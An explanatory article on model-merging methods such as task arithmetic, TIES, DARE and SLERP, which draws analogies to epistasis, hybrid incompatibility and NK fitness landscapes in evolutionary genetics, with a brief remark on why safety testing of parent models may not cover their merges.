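# Why averaging or merging trained models sometimes fails, and what that implies for oversight

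## Ways to combine trained models

Model merging means building one neural network from the numbers inside several others, usually by averaging or adding those numbers. It needs no further training and very little computing. The merged model sometimes does better than every model that went into it and sometimes barely works.

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

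Most people who train large models start from a base model, which somebody else has already trained on a huge general dataset, and train it further on something narrower, such as medical papers or computer code. The result is called a fine-tune. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, one by one, gives a list of the changes that the extra training made. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list a task vector.

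Suppose a network had only two weights, with values (1.0, 2.0) in the base model. One group fine-tunes it on mathematics and ends at (1.4, 1.9). Another group fine-tunes the same base on code and ends at (0.8, 2.6). Subtracting the base weights from each result gives a mathematics task vector of (+0.4, −0.1) and a code task vector of (−0.2, +0.6).

### The basic formulas

The plain average adds up the weights of $n$ models, position by position, and divides by $n$:

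$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$. In the example this gives (1.1, 2.25). A weighted average lets some models count for more:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1$$

With coefficients of 0.75 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, the merged weights are (1.25, 2.075). People usually choose the coefficients $\alpha_i$ by trying several sets and scoring each merged model on data kept out of training.

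Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds the task vectors $\tau_i$, scaled by a number $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the example gives (1.2, 2.5), with both sets of changes at full strength. At $\lambda = 1/2$ it gives (1.1, 2.25), the same as the plain average. In general, averaging $n$ fine-tunes of one base is task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/n$, so an average of ten fine-tunes leaves each task vector at a tenth of its strength.

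Ilharco and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, fine-tuning one model for each of eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and sorting satellite photographs. Adding two task vectors to the base produced a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy. With all eight added, the best merged model kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with almost no loss of fluency.

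All of this arithmetic works position by position, so the models must share an architecture, and weight number 7,000 must play the same role in each model. In all of these experiments, the fine-tuned models also shared a base model.

### TIES, DARE and SLERP

In the two-weight example, the changes to the first weight, +0.4 and −0.2, have opposite signs and partly cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attributed much of the damage in merged models to such conflicts. They also blamed the many small changes that do nothing for a skill and only move the average towards zero. In their tests, a fine-tuned model that kept the largest 20% of its changes and reset the rest to their base values performed about as well as the full one.

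TIES first sets the smaller changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes with that sign.

In the example, if TIES keeps only the larger change in each task vector, it yields (1.4, 2.6). The mathematics fine-tune determines the first weight, and the code fine-tune determines the second. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the choice of sign as majority voting. This is slightly misleading because TIES weights the changes by size, so a single change of −0.5 outweighs two changes of +0.1.

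*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which sets a random share $p$ of the changes in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep their expected total the same. Another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then merges the task vectors.

Using DARE, Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, and 99% in some models, with little effect on performance. These changes were usually no more than 0.002. After continued pre-training, which is longer and heavier training on general text, the changes could reach about 0.03, and DARE stopped working.

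SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. This preserves the length of the weight vectors, which a straight-line average would shorten when the two vectors point in different directions.

For two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ at an angle $\Omega$ to each other, the formula is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\theta_A \sin(\Omega - t\,\Omega) + \theta_B \sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

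with $t$ running from 0, which gives back the first model, to 1, which gives back the second. If the two lists have length 1 and stand at right angles, their plain average has length 0.71, and the SLERP midpoint has length 1. The formula takes only two models. To merge more, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains, people apply it repeatedly, merging the result of one round with the next model, or use a generalised version.

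In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) tested how much these refinements help in a small comparison. They merged Meditron-7B, a version of the language model Llama 2 further trained on medical text, with the chat version of Llama 2, and tested the parents and merges on three medical and three general benchmarks. The percentages of correct answers on three of the six benchmarks appear below.

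| Model | US medical licensing exam | MedMCQA (medical) | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (parent) | 35.90 | 35.45 | 46.37 |
| Meditron (parent) | 38.40 | 24.07 | 33.06 |
| Linear average | 39.10 | 36.65 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 36.91 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 32.27 | 45.03 |
| DARE with TIES | 36.37 | 27.56 | 41.17 |

The linear average beat both parents on all six benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 3.3 points over the better one. On MedMCQA, where each question offers four answers, one parent scored no better than chance. SLERP scored almost the same as the linear average. Goddard and colleagues take SLERP's popularity as a sign that its arc often passes through lower loss than the straight line. Their results give this little support, probably because two models descended from the same base are separated by such a small angle that the arc and the line nearly coincide.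 DARE combined with TIES scored below the better parent on every benchmark. This may be because Meditron went through the kind of continued pre-training for which Yu and colleagues found DARE unsuitable, though Goddard and colleagues did not test this explanation. These results come from one pair of models with one group's settings, so they cannot rank the methods, but they do show that a more elaborate formula does not guarantee a better merge.

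### One model or many

The older way to pool several models is an ensemble, which runs every model on each input and combines the outputs, for instance by averaging the probabilities they assign to the next word. Some papers, including *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024), count ensembles as a form of merging, but an ensemble behaves differently from a merged model and takes more resources to run. An ensemble of ten models needs about ten times the memory and computing of one, while a merge of ten models is a single model of ordinary size that needs only as much as any one of the originals.

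In return, the ensemble's performance is more predictable. Under the usual measures of loss, averaging the members' probabilities gives a loss no higher than the members' average loss, but there is no such guarantee for averaging their weights.

### Who merges models, and why

Merging lets companies train a model's skills separately and then combine them. Following instructions, calling software tools and holding a general conversation each need different training data and scoring, and training for one can make a model worse at another. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model for corporate use that got worse on general tests after long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a single domain. Its developers therefore trained three copies of the same starting model separately and joined them with SLERP. They merged the instruction-following and tool-calling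 specialists first, then merged the result with the generalist. They tried a grid of values for the two mixing coefficients and kept the best merged model.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) used merging to combine specialist models. Other laboratories also train specialists in parallel but combine them differently. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 used specialists to generate answers and then trained a single model on those answers. This form of distillation requires a further round of training, which merging avoids. Companies also use merging to improve the results of fine-tuning. A team usually fine-tunes a model several times with different settings, and averaging the resulting models into a "model soup" often works better than picking the best one.

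Outside the companies, people merge models they can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, many of them fine-tunes of a few well-known base models. Merging lets people combine the abilities of different models. In an example from Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), merging a model that can write code with one that speaks Japanese produces a model that can code in Japanese. People who merge models need neither the original training data nor the hardware to train a model. Arcee's *mergekit*, the most widely known merging toolkit, can run on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

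Crisostomi estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that merged language models often become more popular than their parents, and that descendants of merged models attract 30% more downloads than descendants of comparable unmerged models. However, a model can be popular without anyone having examined it closely.

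### Why it is strange that merging works

*Model Merging*, a NeurIPS 2025 tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, includes a slide that reads, "Averaging weights? That doesn't sound right." The suspicion is reasonable. Each layer of a network works on the output of the one before, so the effect of a weight in an early layer depends on the weights in every later layer, and the loss is a highly non-linear function of all the weights together. Two rounds of training find different combinations of billions of weights that work. Averaging them is done without measuring the loss, and the resulting network has not itself been trained, so there is no obvious reason for it to perform well.

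Plain averaging often works well anyway, as it did in the medical merge. But Yadav and colleagues report that it did poorly on a set of fine-tunes of T5-Large, a language model from Google. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 88.8% on their own tasks, while the model made by averaging their weights scored 59.6% across the same tasks. TIES recovered about half of the loss, reaching 74.4% with its default settings. The medical merge and the plain T5-Large merge both used a simple average of models that shared a base, so the formula alone cannot explain why the first improved on the models it combined and the second scored 29 points lower.

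Failures in merging resemble a problem geneticists have long studied, in which two mutations that are each harmless or even useful can be harmful in the same organism. Geneticists have terms for this problem and mathematical models of how such interactions make good combinations hard to reach by mixing. Whether those ideas apply to neural networks has to be tested, because weights differ from genes and training differs from natural selection.

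Merging also raises a practical question for oversight, which is the testing, monitoring and approval of models by the people responsible for them. Tests apply to a particular set of weights. Suppose a company has thoroughly tested a chat model and found that it refuses dangerous requests, and has separately tested a chemistry specialist and found it accurate. If someone averages the two, which may take only a few minutes, the merged model has weights that neither test covered. A laboratory that tries ten values for each of two mixing coefficients produces a hundred such models. If a merged model's behaviour followed from the behaviour of its parts, an overseer could test the parts once and approve their combinations. Otherwise, each merged model needs its own tests.

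## Epistasis, or how one change alters the effect of another

Epistasis is an interaction between genetic changes in which the effect of one depends on which others are present. Early geneticists used the word for cases where one gene variant hides the effect of another. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, give the example of a variant that causes baldness, which leaves a gene for hair colour with no visible effect. The term now covers any such interaction, within a gene or between genes.

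Measuring it takes four types of organism. Suppose that a mutation can occur at either of two positions in the genes, which geneticists call loci. Write f(00) for the fitness of the original organism, meaning roughly how many offspring it leaves. Write f(10) and f(01) for the fitness with only the first or only the second mutation, and f(11) for the fitness with both. If the mutations did not interact, their effects would add up, and f(11) would equal f(10) + f(01) − f(00). Epistasis is the difference between the actual value and this prediction:

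$$e = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$$

A positive e, or synergy, means that the combined effect of the two changes is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative e means that it is smaller. The same formula works for neural networks if f is a score where higher is better, 00 is the base model, and the two changes are task vectors.

### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

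Geneticists also classify interactions by sign, because e alone does not show whether a change ever switches from helping to harming. In these invented examples, only the fitness with both changes varies.

| Kind of epistasis | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Simple sign | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
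| Reciprocal sign | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

Under magnitude epistasis, the size of an effect changes but its direction does not. For example, the first change adds 0.2 to the original organism but only 0.1 to one that already has the second change. Under simple sign epistasis, the effect of one of the two changes switches direction. For example, the first change adds 0.2 on its own but subtracts 0.05 when the second is present, while the second helps either way. Under reciprocal sign epistasis, both effects switch direction. If each change helps on its own, an organism with both does worse than an organism with either one. Two changes can also be harmful separately and helpful together.

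The value of e also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the fitness values, in the order of the table, are 1, 2, 3 and 5. On the raw scale, e is 5 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 1, which is synergy. But the first change doubles fitness and the second triples it, so if the effects multiplied, the pair would have a fitness of 6, not 5. A logarithmic scale turns multiplication into addition, and on that scale e is ln 5 − ln 2 − ln 3 + ln 1, or about −0.18. Pahujani and Krug point out that anyone looking for interactions must first choose what counts as no interaction.

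Sign epistasis does not have this problem. It depends only on which of two organisms is fitter, and taking logarithms preserves that order.

Epistasis can arise even when the effects of changes on an underlying trait simply add up. Bank (2022), in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, explains that this happens whenever fitness is not a straight-line function of the trait. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* gives an example in which the original organism has the ideal level of activity in a protein. One mutation raises the activity, another lowers it, and each alone halves the organism's fitness. Together they cancel out, and fitness returns to its peak. The four fitness values are 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so e is 1.0, even though the mutations' effects on the protein's activity only add.

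### How synergy makes mixing harmful

Suppose f(00) is 1.0, f(10) and f(01) are both 0.8, and f(11) is 1.2. Then e is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 0.6. Each change lowers f by 0.2 on its own but raises it by 0.4 when the other is already present.

If the two good types, 00 and 11, cross and each offspring inherits each locus from either parent with equal chance, half of the offspring get one change without the other. Their fitness is 0.8, lower than that of either parent. The average fitness is 0.95 across all offspring and 1.1 for the parents. The drop of 0.15 is e/4, and this formula holds for any four fitness values, so stronger synergy in the 11 parent means a larger loss when it is crossed with 00.

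Something similar happens in real plants. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* (Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch, 2024) discusses crosses between oilseed rape and *Brassica rapa*, a related species that also grows as a weed, in which all the hybrids were less fit than both parents. The paper's explanation is that when selection holds a species near an optimum, later genetic changes tend to compensate for the side effects of earlier ones. Crossing then separates the earlier changes from the later ones that compensated for them.

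### Dobzhansky-Muller incompatibilities

Two populations can also become incompatible without either having a harmful mutation. Let f(00), f(10) and f(01) all be 1.0 and f(11) be 0.4, so e is 0.4 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = −0.6. An ancestral population of type 00 splits in two. One half acquires the first change, the other acquires the second, and both keep a fitness of 1.0. If they later interbreed, a hybrid that inherits both changes has a fitness of only 0.4.

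Geneticists call this a Dobzhansky-Muller incompatibility, after Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller. According to *The evolution of postzygotic isolation* (2001), sterile or inviable hybrids often result from genetic changes that work on their normal genetic background but fail when combined. This explained how evolution could produce sterile hybrids when selection should have removed anything that caused sterility. Neither population ever contained the bad combination, so selection could not remove it.

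This case resembles adding task vectors more closely than the synergy example does, because it combines changes that have never been together. In the synergy example, one parent already has both changes and crossing separates them. Here, the ancestor corresponds to the base model, the changes in the two populations to two task vectors, and the hybrid with both changes to the merged model. Each fine-tuned model can work well even if no one has trained or tested the merged one.

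The comparison is only an analogy. A task vector contains up to billions of small changes, and averaging applies each at partial strength, whereas a locus in this model either has the mutation or does not.

The example also shows a limit of classifying interactions by sign. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (Ribeca, Castro and colleagues, 2026) counts any pair that includes a neutral change as magnitude epistasis, so this severe failure would not count as sign epistasis. If each change alone brought a benefit of just 0.01, the same failure would count as reciprocal sign epistasis. The second case is probably closer to fine-tuning, since developers normally keep a fine-tune because it improves something.

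### Orr's snowball

Orr (1995), in *The Population Genetics of Speciation*, modelled how quickly such incompatibilities build up. A new mutation in one population can clash with the other population's variant at any locus where the two already differ. The second mutation therefore has one possible clash, the third has two and the hundredth has 99. After $D$ mutations, the number of pairs that might clash is

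$$\frac{D(D-1)}{2} \approx \frac{D^2}{2}$$

Suppose each pair of mutations has a one in a thousand chance of being incompatible. Ten mutations make 45 pairs, with 0.045 expected incompatibilities. A hundred mutations make 4,950 pairs, with about five expected incompatibilities. Ten times as many mutations produce 110 times as many expected incompatibilities, which is why biologists call this the snowball effect. *Maximization through optimization* notes that incompatibilities that need three loci should grow even faster, with the cube of the number of changes.

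Adding task vectors combines only the new changes from each side, so the count is slightly different. With $a$ changes in one vector and $b$ in the other, there are $a \times b$ pairs between them, so doubling both numbers still quadruples the pairs.

However, the number of incompatibilities grows in proportion to the number of pairs only if the average interaction stays equally strong as the populations diverge. Schneemann and colleagues show that this condition fails in Fisher's geometric model, where fitness depends on how far an organism's traits are from an optimum. When both populations stay near the same optimum, the total harm from interactions in their hybrids grows in proportion to $D$. The number of pairs grows with $D^2$, so the average interaction must shrink roughly as $1/D$, and the model predicts that the number of incompatibilities grows only linearly with $D$.

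The evidence for a snowball is mixed. In *Fine Mapping of Dominant X-Linked Incompatibility Alleles in Drosophila Hybrids*, a quadratic curve fitted the number of incompatibilities between fruit fly species much better than a straight line. *Interspecific Tests of Allelism Reveal the Evolutionary Timing and Pattern of Accumulation* describes a similar snowball for seed sterility in *Solanum*, the genus that includes tomatoes. But Schneemann and colleagues warn that experiments which transfer pieces of chromosome can produce a false snowball, because a piece from a more distant species carries more differences and so is more likely to do harm anyway. Studies that infer the effects of single changes have generally found no snowball.

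Interactions among incompatibilities can also reduce the damage. In *Pervasive antagonistic interactions among hybrid incompatibility loci*, Guerrero, Muir and colleagues (2017) compared 95 tomato lines, each carrying two chromosome segments from a wild relative, with plants that had only one of the segments. To guard against the scale problem, they reported an interaction only where it explained the data better than both adding and multiplying the separate effects. Interactions were common, especially for pollen fertility, and in most of them the two segments together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers had to exclude seven combinations that produced no seed, so they may have missed some of the worst interactions.

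### Why several peaks need reciprocal sign epistasis

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype, or possible combination of gene variants. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at one locus, and a genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all its neighbours. In the synergy example, 00 and 11 are both peaks. A population at 00 that can only move uphill, one mutation at a time, stays there even though 11 is fitter.

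Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the proof in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*.

Let L be the lowest point on the best route between two peaks, where each step changes one locus and the best route is the one whose lowest point is highest. The genotypes just before and after L, called A and B, are both fitter than L. Since A and B differ at two loci, exactly one other genotype, M, also lies between them. If M were fitter than L, replacing L with M would give a route with a higher lowest point, which contradicts the choice of best route. So L and M are both less fit than A and B, and these four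 genotypes show reciprocal sign epistasis.

The reverse does not hold, because a third locus may provide a way around the valley, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) explains. Suppose a third mutation is available in the synergy example. Adding it to the original organism raises fitness from 1.0 to 1.05. Adding the first mutation then gives 1.10, adding the second gives 1.15, and removing the third gives 1.20. Fitness rises at every step, so 00 is no longer a peak. If the remaining combination, the second and third mutations without the first, has a fitness of 0.9, the landscape has a single peak.

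This detour helps a population that evolves step by step, but not hybrids, which get their whole genotype at once. An offspring that inherits only the first mutation still has a fitness of 0.8, so mixing two good genotypes can give a bad one even in a landscape with one peak.

Later work has made the theorem more precise. Saona and colleagues proved that a landscape with $n$ peaks needs at least $n-1$ instances of reciprocal sign epistasis, and Pudwell and Chenette (2022) report the same result. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) notes that a very large landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of loci shows reciprocal sign epistasis. It also cites a partial converse, which Crona and colleagues proved in 2013, that a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis and no simple sign epistasis must have at least two peaks.

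The original theorem assumes that every mutation changes fitness. *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations* shows that without this assumption, a landscape can have several peaks and no reciprocal sign epistasis between any pair of single mutations. The interaction then occurs between groups of mutations. Experimenters may not be able to detect this interaction, because noise makes small effects look like zero.

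The number of peaks also depends on how interactions are distributed among loci. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) compared model landscapes with the same average amount of epistasis. Grouping the interactions into separate blocks of loci slightly increased the number of peaks, but the number fell sharply when only a small share of the loci interacted.

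### How common each kind is

Biologists can measure only small parts of real landscapes, usually every combination of a handful of mutations. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) reviews several such experiments. Among 18 pairs of beneficial mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, six showed significant sign epistasis. In another virus, five of 15 pairs produced a double mutant that was less fit than either single mutant.

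Ribeca and colleagues compared the kinds of sign epistasis in measured landscapes of three to five loci. Simple sign epistasis was much more common than reciprocal sign epistasis where epistasis was weak, and at least about as common where it was strong. For comparison, if every genotype had a random fitness, magnitude, simple sign and reciprocal sign epistasis would each make up a third of all pairs.

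Reciprocal sign epistasis is more common in molecules whose parts must fit together. Ribeca and colleagues used a computer model to calculate the stability of all 450,774 double mutants of a stretch of RNA from a cricket virus. About 20% of the interactions were simple sign epistasis and 18% were reciprocal. Bases in folded RNA bind in matching pairs, so changing one base can break a pair and changing its partner can restore it. In *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010) studied a protein that switches off a gene by binding to a matching piece of DNA. They found 19 peaks, with reciprocal sign epistasis at the lowest points of the best routes between them, as the theorem predicts.

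Results also depend on what the experimenters measure. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the Omicron variant. The mutations could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion different orders, but none of these would have strengthened the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The researchers who ran the study concluded that the variant had spread by evading immunity, which would make binding strength the wrong measure of fitness.

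Szendro and colleagues found that landscapes were smoother when the mutations were already known to work well together, and more rugged when experimenters had chosen them without regard to their combined effect. Bank reports that Fisher's model makes a similar prediction, that mutations that are each beneficial to the same original organism should interact more strongly than mutations that evolved one after another. Fine-tunes made separately from one base model are more like the mutations chosen individually, because each had to work with the base but not with the others.

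## The NK model of rugged landscapes

Researchers can work out how two genetic changes interact from four measurements, but measuring every combination of ten sites with two variants each would take 1,024. Theorists therefore generate artificial landscapes in which they can adjust the amount of epistasis. The best-known method is the NK model, which *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) applied to the way antibodies improve during an immune response. Kauffman and Levin had earlier studied completely random landscapes in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*.

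N is the number of sites, and K is the number of other sites that affect each site's contribution to fitness. Every site has its own table, with one entry for each combination of its own state and the states of those K others. If sites have two states, the table has $2^{K+1}$ entries, each a random number between 0 and 1. Fitness is the mean of the N contributions:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(s_i, s_{i_1}, \ldots, s_{i_K})$$

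Here $s_i$ is the state of site $i$, and the other terms are the states of the K sites that affect it. The random numbers stand in for unknown biochemical detail.

The table below shows two landscapes with three sites. The K = 0 numbers are invented, and the K = 2 numbers come from Kauffman and Weinberger's example.

| Genotype | Contributions, K = 0 | Fitness, K = 0 | Contributions, K = 2 | Fitness, K = 2 |
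|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
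| 111 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |

With K = 0, the first site contributes 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0, regardless of the other sites' states. Each site's best state is likewise independent of the others, so 101 is the only peak, and a population can reach it from any genotype by improving one site at a time. With K = 2, changing any site redraws all three contributions. This landscape has two peaks, 100 and 111, and a population at 111 has to fall to a fitness of 0.63 before it can climb to 0.83.

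### How ruggedness grows with K

When K is N − 1, every change redraws every contribution, so the fitness of a genotype has nothing to do with that of its neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest in a group made up of itself and its N neighbours. Each of these N + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). Multiplying by the number of genotypes gives the average number of peaks:

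$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

A random landscape has 2 peaks on average with three sites, and about 93 with ten. Pahujani and Krug use the same calculation to settle an old disagreement between Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of evolutionary theory. Fisher argued that peaks must be rare when there are many sites, because a peak must be fitter than all of its many neighbours. Wright expected a huge number of peaks. Both are right on a random landscape. With 100 sites, fewer than 1% of genotypes are peaks, but there are still about $10^{28}$ of them.

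Kauffman and Weinberger counted peaks by running uphill walks from 10,000 starting points on each of ten landscapes. With 16 sites, they found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4, 1,109 at K = 8 and 4,370 at K = 15. The formula gives 3,855 for K = 15, and they could not explain why their count was higher.

Neighbouring genotypes also become less alike. A change at one site redraws that site's contribution and those of the sites that depend on it, on average K + 1 of the N. The rest stay the same, so the correlation between the fitness of neighbours is

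$$1 - \frac{K+1}{N}$$

*Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference* (Weinberger, 1990) measures ruggedness by the correlation of fitness along a random walk. With 16 sites, the fitness correlation between genotypes one mutation apart is 0.94 at K = 0, 0.81 at K = 2 and zero at K = 15. Researchers can estimate this correlation from a sample of genotypes, without finding the peaks.

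The weaker the correlation, the less we can infer about one genotype from testing another. Bank points out that ten measurements are enough to predict the fitness of all 1,024 genotypes in a ten-site landscape without epistasis, whereas a completely random landscape requires measuring all 1,024. A ten-site NK landscape with K = 2 falls in between, because 80 random numbers determine all its fitness values.

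Adding sites does not by itself make good solutions harder to find. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with K = 2, uphill walks ended at an average fitness of about 0.70 for 8 sites and 0.71 for 96. When every site affected every other, the average fell from 0.66 for 8 sites to 0.58 for 96. They called this decline towards the landscape's mean of 0.5 a "complexity catastrophe".

### When crossing two peaks helps

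Suppose the two peaks of the K = 2 landscape cross, and each offspring inherits each site from either parent with equal probability. The parents agree on the first site, so the offspring are 100, 111, 110 and 101 in equal shares. Their average fitness is 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the parents. This loss is a quarter of the epistasis between the two differing sites, and that epistasis is 0.5. With K = 0, crossing does not lower average fitness, and it can produce offspring fitter than either parent. If 100 (fitness 0.60) crosses with 001 (0.50), a quarter of the offspring are 101, with a fitness of 0.70.

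One of Kauffman's two conditions for recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, to be useful on a rugged landscape is that the high peaks lie near one another. An offspring has the state of one parent or the other at every site, so it lies between them, and if the good genotypes cluster, the genotypes between them are likely to be good too. Kauffman and Weinberger found such clustering at K = 2, where the highest peaks were closest together and uphill walks reached them from the largest areas. As K grows, the high peaks spread out more evenly, according to Wang and Dai's *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* (2019).

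Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) explain in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* why peaks have features in common. If fitness is a sum of contributions that each involve only a few traits, every peak is a different way of satisfying the same constraints. A completely random landscape has no shared constraints, so the location of one peak gives no information about where the others are.

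The distance between the parents matters as well. An offspring keeps a site's contribution intact if all the K + 1 sites that determine it match the same parent. If the parents differ at a share $\delta$ of their sites, the expected share of contributions that survive is about

$$2\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{K+1} - (1-\delta)^{K+1}$$

With K = 4, parents that differ at a tenth of their sites pass on 96% of fitness contributions intact, while unrelated parents, which differ at about half of their sites, pass on only 44%. The rest are in effect new random draws averaging 0.5. With K = 0, all contributions survive no matter how much the parents differ. The formula behind these percentages is inferred from the model's definition and is not a published result.

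Kauffman's other condition is that the parts of the system are nearly independent, but this helps only if mixing keeps each part whole. For example, suppose six sites form two independent blocks of three, each following the K = 2 table above. One parent has 100 in the first block and 111 in the second, and the other has 111 in the first and 100 in the second, so both have a fitness of 0.77. If offspring inherit whole blocks, their average fitness is still 0.77, and a quarter of them get 100 in both blocks and score 0.83. If they inherit site by site, the average drops to 0.64.

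### Mixability

Sex breaks up good combinations of genes in every generation, which makes it puzzling that so many species reproduce sexually. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) proposed that breaking up these combinations is part of the explanation. Sex keeps putting each gene variant into new combinations, so selection favours variants that perform well in many of them, a property they called mixability.

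Suppose variant A1 of one gene gives a fitness of 1.2 with variant B1 of another gene, 0.9 with B2 and 0.4 with B3, while A2 gives 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0. If the three B variants are equally common, A1 averages 0.83 and A2 averages 1.0, so A2 spreads faster even though A1 with B1 is the best pair. *Why Sex* (Simons Foundation, 2010) describes simulations in which the best pair took over the asexual population, while variants that did well on average across partners took over the sexual one. Livnat and colleagues found that this effect occurs before the population reaches its final state, which is why earlier theory had missed it.

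*The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* credits mixability theory with motivating dropout, a key advance behind the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units.

Mixability theory gives no reason to expect separately made fine-tunes to merge well, because they have not been under comparable pressure to work in combination. Dropout gives no such reason either, because it mixes the parts of a single network.

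### Gains that do not last

*Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (Nowak, Neidhart et al., 2014) simulated populations with and without recombination on landscapes of 16 sites. Most of the landscapes combined a steady slope with random bumps, and populations started at a poorly adapted genotype. At first, the recombining population fell slightly behind because it kept a wider variety of genotypes, many of them unfit. In most cases it then moved ahead by combining helpful mutations that had arisen in different individuals. Later it got stuck on a local peak, and the population without recombination always overtook it. NK landscapes produced the same pattern. On a smooth landscape, both populations reached the top, and the recombining one got there sooner.

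The K = 2 table shows why recombination can trap a population. Suppose nearly everyone is at 111 and one individual has reached the higher peak, 100. Its mates are almost all 111, so only a quarter of its offspring are 100, and half of its offspring fall into the valley between the peaks. Without recombination, it would pass on its genotype intact, apart from new mutations.

Results from other simulations are mixed. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) used measured landscapes and found only a small advantage for recombination, which hardly mattered in the long run because escaping from local peaks took most of the time. It cites Hadany and Beker, who found a general advantage for recombination in small populations on NK landscapes. Cooper and Kerr, in *Recombination Can Aid Adaptation of Spatially Structured Populations on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found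 that recombination can also help populations that are divided across space.

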